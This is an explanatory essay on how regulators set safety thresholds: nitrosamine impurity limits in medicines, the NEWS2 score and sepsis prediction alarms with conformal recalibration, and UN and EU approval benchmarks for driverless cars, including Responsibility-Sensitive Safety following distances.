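Even a default this strict doesn't cover every impurity. The Australian regulator TGA's *Established acceptable intake for nitrosamines in medicines* (2025) limits the nitrosamine NMPEA to 8 nanograms a day, but allows 78,000 nanograms a day of the nitrosamine that can form from the painkiller diclofenac. These limits differ by a factor of almost 10,000, so any single default strict enough for the most dangerous nitrosamines will be much too strict for most of the others.

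The default became harder to meet as laboratories found more nitrosamines that form from the drug molecule itself. EMA cites an estimate that about 40% of marketed products could be at risk. Manufacturers can often avoid or remove nitrosamines that form while they make the active ingredient, but they can't purify a finished tablet, and removing the vulnerable part of the molecule would change the drug.

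In July 2023, EMA and other regulators replaced the default for these cases with five categories based on structure. Kruhlak, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Determining recommended acceptable intake limits for N-nitrosamine impurities in pharmaceuticals*, describe how regulators developed them. The examples below are from TGA's list:

| Category | Limit (nanograms a day) | Medicine with a nitrosamine in this category |
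|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | Betahistine |
| 2 | 100 | Adrenaline |
| 3 | 400 | Mirtazapine |
| 4 | 1,500 | Metoprolol |
| 5 | 1,500 | Enalapril |

The categories are based on how the body activates nitrosamines. Enzymes have to attack a hydrogen atom on a carbon next to the nitrogen before the molecule can damage DNA, and some structures make that harder. NDEA has two ethyl groups, each with two such hydrogens. Its limit, based on animal data, is 26.5 nanograms a day. Replacing one ethyl group with an isopropyl group, which has only one such hydrogen, gives a category 3 chemical with a limit of 400 nanograms a day. Replacing both gives a category 5 chemical with a limit of 1,500.

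Regulators don't expect category 5 chemicals to cause mutations or cancer, yet they still apply the 1,500 nanogram limit, presumably in case the prediction is wrong. *Revisiting the Landscape of Potential Small and Drug Substance Related Nitrosamines* (2023) found that most potential nitrosamines from secondary amines, a common type of drug molecule, fall in categories 4 and 5. The categories raised the limit for these nitrosamines from 18 to 1,500 nanograms.

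### Evidence that can change a nitrosamine limit

The category limit is itself provisional. EMA's *Questions and answers for marketing authorisation holders/applicants on the CHMP Opinion* (2025) sets out what can replace it:

- Adequate cancer data on the nitrosamine itself lead to a limit calculated from its TD50.
- Good cancer data on a closely related nitrosamine can serve as the starting point instead.
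- A negative enhanced Ames test raises the limit to 1,500 nanograms.
- A negative mutation study in genetically modified rodents allows the manufacturer to treat the nitrosamine as an ordinary impurity.

Regulators have relaxed several limits. EMA re-evaluated the two isopropyl chemicals above under the categories, and the trade publisher GMP Publishing described "significant increases" in their limits. TGA now lists the nitrosamines of ciprofloxacin, lisinopril and nebivolol as non-mutagenic, after updates in 2024 and 2025. EMA's rules also allow for limits to fall. A manufacturer whose product contains too much of a nitrosamine has three years from the first published limit to fix the problem, and that period doesn't restart if EMA later lowers the limit.

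The rules, however, give manufacturers more reason to look for limits that are too strict than for limits that are too loose. For a category 1 nitrosamine, a negative Ames test raises the limit 83 times, while a positive one leaves the manufacturer with the category limit or a limit based on data from a related chemical. For a nitrosamine whose limit is already 1,500 nanograms a day, a negative test gains nothing. If regulators have put a dangerous chemical in category 4 because of its structure, its manufacturer has little commercial reason to discover the danger. A run of upward revisions is therefore weak evidence that the categories are too cautious overall. Testing a random sample of chemicals from every category would be a fairer test.

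In *Control of N-nitrosamine impurities in drug products*, Ponting, Czich and colleagues (2025) propose developing the categories further and supporting more limits for individual compounds. EMA had published more than 170 nitrosamine limits by July 2025 and updated its list again in March 2026, according to the trade notice *CMDh/EMA* (2026).

### Recalls and shortages

EMA acknowledges that the first recalls, of valsartan and related medicines after 2018, caused "critical shortages". In 2020, European regulators suspended all medicines containing ranitidine, a drug that reduces stomach acid, because it seemed to break down into NDMA in storage and perhaps in the body.

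Medicines for Europe, the generic drug industry's association, calls many of the limits "unworkable" in its *Review of Nitrosamine drug substance related impurities in Pharma report* (2023). It argues that recalls of essential medicines can endanger patients who have no other treatment. EMA considers later disruptions relatively few and critical shortages exceptional. Both have a stake, since the association's members pay for compliance and EMA is judging its own programme. The two accounts may also describe different periods, because the association published its review only three months after the categories were introduced.

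Manufacturers divide the daily limit by the medicine's maximum daily dose to get the highest concentration allowed, which a laboratory must then be able to measure. The result is 320 parts per billion for NDMA in a medicine taken at 300 mg a day, and 6 parts per billion for a category 1 nitrosamine in a medicine taken at 3,000 mg a day. EMA accepts that at high doses the limit may be lower than a laboratory can reliably measure.

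A rough calculation shows why an immediate recall can be the worse choice. Suppose a million people take a blood-pressure medicine with ten times the permitted NDMA for three years. Under ICH's assumptions, this would cause about four extra cancers over their lifetimes. A sudden shortage of the medicine could plausibly do more harm than that. But taking the contaminated medicine for life would cause about 100 extra cancers, so the manufacturer still has to fix the problem.

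EMA's temporary limits follow this reasoning. While a manufacturer fixes its process, regulators may allow 6.7 times the normal limit for long treatments and 13.3 times for treatments of up to a year, usually with a ceiling of 1,500 nanograms a day. These multiples are ICH's limits for shorter treatments, 10 and 20 micrograms a day, divided by its lifetime limit of 1.5 micrograms a day. Three years at 6.7 times the normal limit uses up about 29% of the total dose that ICH would allow over a lifetime.

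### Are the stacked margins too cautious?

The NDMA limit is based on data from the most sensitive animals, a straight-line extrapolation of risk down to zero dose, and the assumption that a patient takes the maximum dose of the medicine every day for life. Each of these choices is cautious, but nobody directly chose the safety margin they produce together.

Such choices multiply. Suppose two default factors of 10 are each large enough for 95% of cases, and the differences they allow for have a typical value of zero and vary independently on a logarithmic scale. The combined factor of 100 then covers 99% of cases, while a factor of 26 would cover 95%. With three such factors, the product is 1,000, while 54 would cover 95%. On these assumptions, anyone who wants 95% protection and multiplies three defaults sets a limit about 18 times too strict.

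The independence assumption matters most here. If the same property, such as a slow enzyme, makes people more sensitive than rats and some people more sensitive than others, the two differences tend to occur together. If they always did, the full factor of 100 would be needed to cover 95% of cases. A default factor may also cover fewer than 95% of cases, and the list of factors may be incomplete. Extra caution elsewhere can make up for these problems only by chance.

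The assumption about treatment length looks the least defensible for nitrosamines. EMA doesn't normally allow higher limits for short treatments, so the adrenaline nitrosamine has a limit of 100 nanograms a day, as if patients took adrenaline daily for life, though many people receive the drug only in an emergency. ICH's usual allowance for treatments under a month would make the limit 80 times higher.

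EMA is also stricter about mixtures. Under M7, two untested impurities may each be present at the full 1.5 micrograms, so their combined theoretical risk can reach 2 in 100,000. EMA limits the combined risk from all nitrosamines in a medicine to 1 in 100,000. In its example, a batch has NDMA at 12% of its limit and NDEA at 50%, so it passes because the total, 62%, is below 100%. EMA still wants manufacturers to reduce nitrosamines as far as possible below the limit, whereas M7 requires no further reduction once an ordinary DNA-damaging impurity is within its limit.

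ICH plans to set out a common approach in an addendum on nitrosamines. Its work plan, quoted in USP's *ICH M7 & Nitrosamines Impurities*, schedules a draft for public comment in May 2027 and adoption in May 2028, almost ten years after the first report of NDMA in valsartan.

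## Alarms for hospital patients who are getting worse

A manufacturer can usually resolve a false alarm about an impurity with a laboratory test, but on a hospital ward a nurse or doctor has to answer every false alarm in person, which takes time from other patients. Missing a patient who is getting worse is more harmful than a false alarm. Many hospital alarms look for sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in deaths.

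### A score from six measurements

British hospitals have an external standard for these alarms, a score called NEWS2. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) describes it and revises a version from 2012. Before 2012, hospitals used many different scores, and a nurse who changed jobs might not know how to read the new hospital's score.

Staff take six routine measurements and give each one points based on how far it is from normal. They add 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen.

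| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | Newly confused or not fully awake |
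| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

A total of 5 or 6 calls for an urgent review by a ward doctor or specialist nurse. At 7 or more, a team with critical-care skills should come at once, and the patient usually moves to a unit with closer monitoring. Suppose a patient takes 22 breaths a minute, has an oxygen saturation of 95%, a blood pressure of 108 and a pulse of 95, and is otherwise normal. None of these readings would alarm anyone alone, but their scores add up to 5.

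### How the College chose 5 and 7

The working group that designed the score had 198,755 sets of measurements from 35,585 emergency admissions to one UK hospital. It looked at how often each possible threshold would raise an alert and how well the alerts predicted death. The group also relied on its members' clinical opinion, particularly when assigning points. About 5% of patients in a typical admissions unit score 5 or more, which the College considers a suitable level for calling a response team.

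On the same data, NEWS needed fewer alerts than any of 33 other scores to predict a cardiac arrest, an unplanned transfer to intensive care or a death within 24 hours. But the Royal College of Physicians says its group used this database to develop NEWS, which gave the score an advantage. Later studies in other hospitals and countries are better evidence, and they found that NEWS predicts deterioration well.

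The evidence for 5 looks stronger than the evidence for 7. The College reports what happened to 2,003 emergency patients with sepsis, by their first score:

| First score | Died within 30 days | Died or went to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 5.5% | 8% |
| 5–6 | 11.3% | 23% |
| 7–8 | 13.3% | 27% |
| 9–20 | 27.6% | 35% |

The death rate doubles at 5, barely changes at 7 and doubles again at 9. These patients all had sepsis, so the pattern could differ in others. Still, a committee with only this table would probably have put the second threshold at 9. One argument for 7 is that an emergency team should arrive before the risk peaks.

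The College has already changed one of the triggers in response to evidence. In the 2012 version, a single measurement worth 3 points set off the same response as a total of 5. A later analysis found that this extra trigger would add 40% to the workload and find only 3% more of the patients who came to harm. Finding each additional patient therefore took about 13 times as many calls as finding the average one (40 divided by 3). The College downgraded the trigger in 2017, and a single extreme value now prompts a review by a ward doctor.

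The other important revision concerned patients with long-term lung disease who retain carbon dioxide. Their oxygen saturation should be between 88% and 92%. Under the 2012 rules, such a patient on oxygen with a saturation of 90% scored 5 despite being within the target range. Staff could lower the score by giving more oxygen, which is dangerous for these patients. NEWS2 gives them a separate scale, on which a saturation of 88–92% scores 0. Like a machine's baseline, the scale allows for what is normal in one individual, but a clinician has to choose it after a blood test has confirmed the condition, not on the basis of a run of low readings alone.

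The College wants every hospital to keep the same points and thresholds, even when software calculates the score. This makes training easier and helps ambulance crews and ward staff understand each other, but it also means hospitals can't adjust the alarm to their own patients or staffing.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Three numbers determine how many alarms are correct. Prevalence, π, is the share of patients who have or will develop the condition. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of those patients that the alarm catches. Specificity, *c*, is the share of other patients that it leaves alone. The share of alerts that are correct is then

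*s*π / (*s*π + (1 − *c*)(1 − π))

At a prevalence of 7%, 70 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. With a sensitivity of 33%, the alarm catches 23 of them and misses 47. With a specificity of 83%, it also goes off for 17% of the other 930, which is 158 people. Only 23 of the 181 alerts, or 13%, are correct. Most alerts are false despite the 83% specificity because there are 13 patients without sepsis for every patient with it.

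Lowering the threshold catches more cases and raises more false alarms. To see how many more, assume that the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow two bell curves of equal width. In the table below, the weaker model matches the example above. The stronger one has a sensitivity of 60% when its specificity is 88%, a result that a newer sepsis model achieved at a hospital in Oregon. Twenty nurses share the alerts from 1,000 patients a week, with one alert per flagged patient:

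| Cases caught | Cases missed | Weaker model: alerts per nurse | Weaker model: alerts that are correct | Stronger model: alerts per nurse | Stronger model: alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 47 | 9 | 13% | 3 | 45% |
| 60% | 28 | 21 | 10% | 8 | 27% |
| 80% | 14 | 32 | 9% | 16 | 18% |
| 90% | 7 | 39 | 8% | 24 | 13% |

As the threshold falls, each extra case caught takes more extra alerts. With the stronger model, raising the share of cases caught from 60% to 80% takes about 12 extra alerts per extra case, and raising it from 80% to 90% takes about 23.

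The table assumes that staff respond to every alert. The College's working group worried about "alert fatigue", in which staff receive so many unnecessary alerts that they can't respond properly to any of them. Suppose nurses act on 90% of alerts when the alarm catches 60% of cases, but on only 60% of alerts when it catches 80%. Then 54% of patients with sepsis get help at the first setting and 48% at the second, so the more cautious threshold protects fewer people. These response rates are invented, but a hospital could measure its own by checking how often someone sees the patient after an alert.

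### Learned sepsis models

Epic Systems, an American company that makes electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model used fixed weights to combine facts from a patient's record, including whether the patient was on antibiotics. The model could therefore raise an alarm about someone whose doctor already suspected an infection.

Outside researchers published a validation of this first version in 2021, and others followed. They usually measured the AUROC, the probability that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several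 of Epic's prediction tools did worse in outside studies than in Epic's own figures, and that results varied widely between hospitals.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Each system had trained the model locally before using it. The researchers then found the cut-off, on a scale from 0 to 100, that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each site:

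| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Cut-off | AUROC | Specificity | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon (OHSU) | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

The second version was better than the first at every site. At the same sensitivity, only 7% to 14% of the first version's alerts were correct, and its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84. But in August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, and 95 were using the second.

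The cut-offs matter most to anyone who has to borrow one. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's cut-off of 37, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's cut-off of 14. Training the models locally did not remove this difference in cut-offs. A better model doesn't guarantee more accurate alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

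The 60% figure overstates the model's sensitivity. During a patient's first hour, the model gives no reliable score until a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before they had one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there to about 42%.

Michigan had about 270 visits a day during the study. At its cut-off, the model would have flagged about 50 new patients a day, six or seven of whom later developed sepsis. This counts each patient once, but the model updates its score every 15 minutes. If every score above the cut-off counts as an alert, staff at the four sites would have to check between 21 and 35 alerts to find one that was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first greatly reduces the number of alerts,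 but the remaining ones are no more accurate.

An alarm is only useful if it comes before the staff notice the problem. When the model gave a correct warning, it typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. However, the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone took a culture and gave antibiotics, so it could not count a patient whom nobody treated. An alert might also have prompted staff to order the culture and antibiotics, which would make the alert look correct. The share of patients with sepsis did not change after the new model arrived, which suggests that this effect was small.

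Wong and colleagues did not design their study to show whether the alerts saved lives, and they call for research on that question. The Royal College of Physicians explains that it is hard to answer because, if patients do no better after a hospital introduces a score, the score may be poor or staff may not have responded to its alarms.

### Recalibrating with few local cases

A hospital with only a few dozen sepsis cases can't retrain a model, but it may be able to correct the model's overall level. Suppose the model predicts an average risk of 4%, while 2% of local patients develop sepsis. Multiplying each patient's predicted odds by

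(0.02/0.98) / (0.04/0.96) = 0.49

roughly corrects the predictions. Twenty cases are a thin basis even for this, because they are compatible with a true rate between about 0.6 and 1.5 times the observed one. The correction also leaves patients in the same order, so it can't help the model tell sick patients from well ones. It only makes the stated risks more realistic.

If the hospital cares mainly about missed cases, it can keep the scores unchanged and choose a new cut-off. Wong and colleagues found each site's cut-off using the same patients on whom they reported its performance. A hospital has to set its cut-off in advance, and one that catches 60% of the cases in a small sample may catch a smaller share of later cases, so the hospital needs to allow a margin.

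Conformal risk control is a method for calculating that margin. The original paper is *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). For a sepsis alarm, the procedure is:

1. Choose a target α, the highest acceptable share of missed cases.
2. Collect *n* recent local patients who developed sepsis, and note each one's highest score beforehand.
3. For each possible cut-off, work out the observed risk *R*, the share of these patients whom the alarm would have missed.
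4. Use the highest cut-off for which (*n*/(*n* + 1))*R* + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The expression in the last step is the miss rate the hospital would have if it added one more patient and the alarm missed that patient too. This pessimism about the next patient supplies the margin. *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026) writes the same rule as

*R* ≤ α − (1 − α)/*n*

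so the margin is (1 − α)/*n*, which shrinks as cases accumulate. A toxicologist's default factor of 10 stays the same until someone decides to change it.

With a target of 5%, the hospital needs at least 19 cases, because the rule requires 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ 0.05 even if the alarm missed none of the *n* patients. With 19, it has to set the cut-off low enough to catch all of them. One miss in 20 cases is an observed rate of exactly 5%, but the rule allows no misses until there are 39 cases. A hospital with only 10 cases can meet the target only by flagging everyone. Otherwise, it can accept a target of about 9%, or use a borrowed cut-off while it waits for more cases.

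A hospital that admits 10 patients a day, 3.5% of whom develop sepsis, would have nineteen cases in about eight weeks.

The guarantee holds only on average over many hospitals that follow the procedure. If each hospital sets its cut-off at the lowest score among 19 cases, their average miss rate will be at most 5%, but up to 38% of them will have a miss rate above 5%, and up to 14% will have one above 10%. A hospital that wants 95% confidence that its own miss rate is at most 5% needs 59 cases without a miss, a number that comes from the same equation as the rule of three.

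The method can also be too cautious. *Conformal Risk Control* gives an example in which the average risk is almost 2/(*n* + 1) below the target. With *n* = 99 cases, that is nearly two percentage points, and a hospital would get unnecessary alerts as a result.

The method also cannot improve a poor model. The stronger model in the earlier table would have to flag about 61% of all patients to miss only 5% of cases. The hospital would have its guarantee, but nurses could hardly use an alarm that went off so often. A limit of 40% missed cases, which the cut-offs in Wong and colleagues' study allowed, is much easier to meet. With 30 local cases, the rule then permits 11 misses, one fewer than without the margin.

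The rule also requires that lowering the cut-off never increases the loss. That is true of missed cases, but not of a combined cost that includes false alarms. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows what can still be guaranteed in such cases. If a hospital chooses among *m* cut-offs and the cost per patient lies between 0 and 1, the average cost can exceed the target by at most

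√(ln(2*m*)/(2*n*)) + 1/(2√(2*n* ln(2*m*)))

For 101 cut-offs and 100 patients, the excess is 18 percentage points, so a 5% target guarantees only a limit of 23%. With 10,000 patients, the excess falls to about 1.8 points. *n* counts all patients, including those without sepsis, so a large hospital could collect 10,000 in a few months. A small hospital would do better to control missed cases with the simple rule and check the number of alerts separately.

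### When future patients differ from the sample

The guarantee assumes that the next patient comes from the same population as the sample. A flu season, a new cancer ward or a slower laboratory could break this assumption. The alarm could also break it by prompting doctors to order tests earlier.

A change in the mix of patients can be enough to make an alarm fail its safety target. Wong and colleagues think Epic's model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before admission than sepsis that develops in hospital. Suppose a cut-off misses 30% of the first kind and 55% of the second, and the target is to miss at most 40% overall. If 70% of cases begin before admission, the alarm misses 37.5% and meets the target. If that share drops to 40%, the alarm misses 45% and fails, although neither the model nor the disease has changed. Even before the drop, the alarm missed more than half of the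 cases that developed in hospital, which the overall figure doesn't show.

The labelled sample may also leave out some patients with sepsis because staff overlooked them. These are probably the patients whose signs were hardest to detect, so the calculated miss rate will be too low. Doctors could find some of them by reviewing a random selection of records, including those of patients who never had an alert or a diagnosis.

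### Agreeing on changes in advance

A hospital that recalibrates its alarm every few months changes a medical device each time. In the United States, the manufacturer generally has to make a new submission to the FDA before a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed an exception through a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. The plan may cover both manual changes and changes the software makes automatically.

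The current guidance for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued in August 2025. It followed a version from December 2024, according to the National Law Review. A plan has three parts, and a manufacturer could use them to put a sepsis threshold in writing. The entries on the right are invented:

| Part of the plan | Possible entry for a sepsis alarm |
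|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each hospital may set its cut-off between 14 and 37. |
| Modification protocol | Use at least 30 recent local cases and the conformal rule with a 40% target. Test the new cut-off on later patients. Keep the old one if the new one misses more than 40% of cases or flags more than 20% of patients. |
| Impact assessment | Weigh the harm from missed cases against the extra alerts, and explain how staff will notice a problem and restore the old cut-off. |

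The protocol has to include the acceptance criteria, so the manufacturer can't choose them after seeing the results. The range stops a series of small changes from moving the cut-off far from the values the FDA reviewed. A plan also can't list every change a manufacturer might want to make. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the FDA's 2024 draft guidance for devices in general wanted only a few specific changes that the manufacturer could test.

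The invented plan's weak point is its test on later patients. With 30 new cases and a true miss rate of 40%, the alarm could easily miss anywhere from 7 to 17 of them, so the hospital would often reject a good cut-off or accept a bad one. Pooling results from several hospitals would make the test more reliable but could hide a problem at one of them. The December 2024 guidance says that test data should generally come from several sites that didn't supply training data. That is a sensible way to test a model, but it can't confirm that a cut-off suits a particular hospital.

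The law also limits drift between products. A company that compares its new device with an older one must use the version of the older device that the FDA authorised, without any changes later made under its plan. This partly addresses the problem with the insulin revisions, where each comparison with the latest version could allow a little more harm, but drift can still occur through a series of separately authorised devices.

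Not all sepsis alarms have such a plan. On 30 April 2026, the FDA cleared Bayesian Health's Sepsis Flagging Device, which analyses 115 items from a patient's record and displays the words "Sepsis Risk High". The FDA database lists no authorised change plan for it. The company will have to make a new submission if it wants to change the flag's threshold in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

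Bayesian Health compared its device with Sepsis ImmunoScore, which in 2024 became the first AI sepsis tool that the FDA authorised. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported at the time that hospitals were already using sepsis tools without FDA review. ImmunoScore makes one prediction, for a patient whose doctor suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. Bayesian Health's device monitors adult patients continuously, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. If a tool had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 88%, 56% of its alerts would be correct in a group where 20% of patients have sepsis, but only 13% in a group where 3% do. A threshold that works well for suspected cases could therefore produce far too many false alarms if a hospital applied it to all patients.

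## Approving driverless cars against a human benchmark

A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to overrule the system, so regulators want evidence about the automated driving system, the hardware and software that do all the driving, before the car goes on the road. The manufacturer designs each system for particular conditions, its operational design domain, which might be the streets of one city in any weather except snow. Within those conditions, regulators compare the system with a human driver, but it is hard to turn the familiar idea of a good driver into a threshold.

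### The UN rules of 2026

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two closely related texts. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, as in the European Union. Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States.

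The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must also have company procedures for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life, known as a safety management system, and let auditors inspect them. It must write a safety case, monitor the cars once they are in use, and report dangerous events to the authorities.

These rules don't yet bind anyone. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said they were expected to enter into force about a month after the vote, but a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July still lists Regulation 185 as a draft. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months, a period that ends in late January 2027. The global regulation has no direct legal force. Each country decides how much of it to put into national law,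 according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. NHTSA is updating its own voluntary guidance.

The regulations do not define the careful driver numerically. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* found general requirements in the draft global text, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", but no quantitative ones. The omission was deliberate. According to minutes reproduced in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), by the vehicle regulation tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group's Japanese co-chair told WP.29 that the texts rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

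Manufacturers will therefore have to define the careful driver themselves. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies the concept and allows for national differences. The manufacturer could compare its system with a model of a driver, a description of how careful drivers behave, or both, and the proposal does not favour either approach.

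The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is sound as a general idea but insufficient without objective criteria. This seems right, because two manufacturers could choose different model drivers and both claim to have matched a careful human. According to GlobalAutoRegs, British officials have since identified a related gap in a paper on Regulation 185, where some requirements have no matching assessment rules and some assessment rules match no requirement.

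### Two ways to put numbers on a driver

An older rule, UN Regulation 157, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It includes a simulation of how a careful driver would respond when another car cuts in, the car ahead brakes, or the car ahead swerves away and reveals an obstacle. The simulated driver takes some time to recognise the danger and some more to start braking, then brakes up to a fixed maximum. The system has to avoid any crash that this driver would have avoided.

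The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles in the EU, has a similar rule for cut-ins but bases it on what a machine can do. The rule uses the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. The driverless car must avoid the crash if that time, when the other vehicle enters its lane, is above

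*v*/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where *v* is the speed at which the gap is closing, β is the car's maximum braking, ρ is the time it takes to start braking and τ is the time it takes to reach full braking. The first term comes from the distance *v*²/(2β) needed to lose the excess speed, divided by *v*. The car loses the whole of ρ and about half of τ before it is braking properly.

The Commission assumes 0.1 seconds for ρ, 0.3 seconds for τ and 6 m/s² for β. For cut-ins when passengers are standing or unbelted, it lowers β to 2.4 m/s², presumably because harder braking would throw people over. The last column below applies the formula to a driver who brakes equally hard but takes 1.5 seconds to react. The Commission uses that reaction time elsewhere in the regulation, for drivers who have priority when a driverless car pulls out in front of them.

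| Closing speed | Driverless car, belted passengers | Driverless car, standing passengers | Driver with a 1.5 s reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s | 1.32 s | 2.11 s |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s | 2.47 s | 2.58 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 3.63 s | 3.04 s |

If a car cuts in two seconds ahead at a closing speed of 60 km/h, a driverless car with belted passengers has to avoid it, while the driver in the last column would hit it. An alert driver often reacts faster than 1.5 seconds, so the real difference is smaller, but the rule still requires more than human reactions. It is also more lenient for a bus when passengers are standing than when everyone is belted, so some of the safety margin protects the people inside by putting those in the other vehicle at greater risk. For pedestrians and cyclists, the Commission assumes braking at 6 m/s² whether or not passengers are standing.

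Both rules cover only the last few seconds before a possible crash. A careful driver sees a car drifting towards the lane line and slows down before there is any emergency. The Commission requires "anticipatory behaviour" but sets no numerical threshold for it. A system could therefore pass every cut-in test and still get into twice as many emergencies as a careful driver.

An overall death rate includes the results of both good and bad anticipation. In a footnote, the Commission suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour) as an indicative target for bringing a system to market. It derived the figure from EU accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show it leads to an absence of unreasonable risk.

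Because the target is per hour, it favours slow vehicles. One death in 10 million hours is one per 200 million km for a shuttle that averages 20 km/h, and one per 800 million km for a truck that averages 80 km/h. The shuttle could kill four times as many people per kilometre as the truck and still meet the target. The target also ignores injuries and doesn't distinguish between passenger and pedestrian deaths. Manufacturers also can't measure a rate this low before launch.

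Careful drivers also have a lower death rate than traffic as a whole. The Commission defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service, whereas the UN benchmark is a competent and careful driver. Suppose drunk, speeding and distracted drivers account for a tenth of all driving time and half of all deaths. The other drivers then have a death rate 44% below the average, because they cause half of the deaths in nine-tenths of the time. If the average for all drivers is 10⁻⁷, the careful-driver target would be about 5.6 × 10⁻⁸. These shares are invented, but anyone who bases a threshold on a human death rate has to decide which drivers to include.

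In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 American adults in December 2024, 68% thought safety standards should be stricter for driverless vehicles than for ordinary ones.

### A following distance built from assumptions

In 2017, Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which uses a set of rules rather than a simulated human driver. A car that follows the rules would not cause a crash as long as other road users stay within stated limits. The rules are simple enough to work as a safety filter on a learned driving system, much like the shields that check a robot arm's movements.

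The best-known RSS rule sets the following distance. It imagines that the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a response time ρ to react, and in the worst case it is accelerating during that time. Then it brakes with at least a certain force. The gap has to be large enough that the car behind stops before it reaches the car ahead:

*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*ᵣ) − *v*ₐ²/(2*b*ₐ)

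Here *v*ᵣ and *v*ₐ are the speeds of the cars behind and ahead, *a* is the greatest acceleration of the car behind during the response time, *b*ᵣ is the least braking it will then apply, and *b*ₐ is the hardest braking of the car ahead.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s². The car behind takes 0.5 seconds to respond and accelerates at 3 m/s² during that time. The car ahead stops in 25 m. The car behind covers 10.4 m before it starts to brake, and is then moving at 21.5 m/s. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 m to stop, so the gap has to be 43 m. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 38.5 m, and the gap can be 24 m.

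If every car in a lane is 5 m long and keeps exactly the required gap, the choice has a large effect on traffic:

| Least braking of the car behind | Gap | Time between bumpers | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 43 m | 2.2 s | about 1,500 |
| 6 m/s² | 24 m | 1.2 s | about 2,500 |

Other drivers are also more likely to move into the larger gap. A car that cuts into the middle of a 43 m gap has 19 m in front of it and 19 m behind. The driverless car is then too close, and RSS requires it to brake until the gap is safe again. If the new car continues at 20 m/s and the driverless car brakes at 4 m/s², the driverless car has to slow to about 16 m/s in one second, which its passengers and the drivers behind would notice. It can't return to 20 m/s until the gap is 43 m again, and another driver may move into that gap too. Fewer drivers would try to cut into a 24 m gap, because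 it would leave less than 10 m in front of the new car and behind it.

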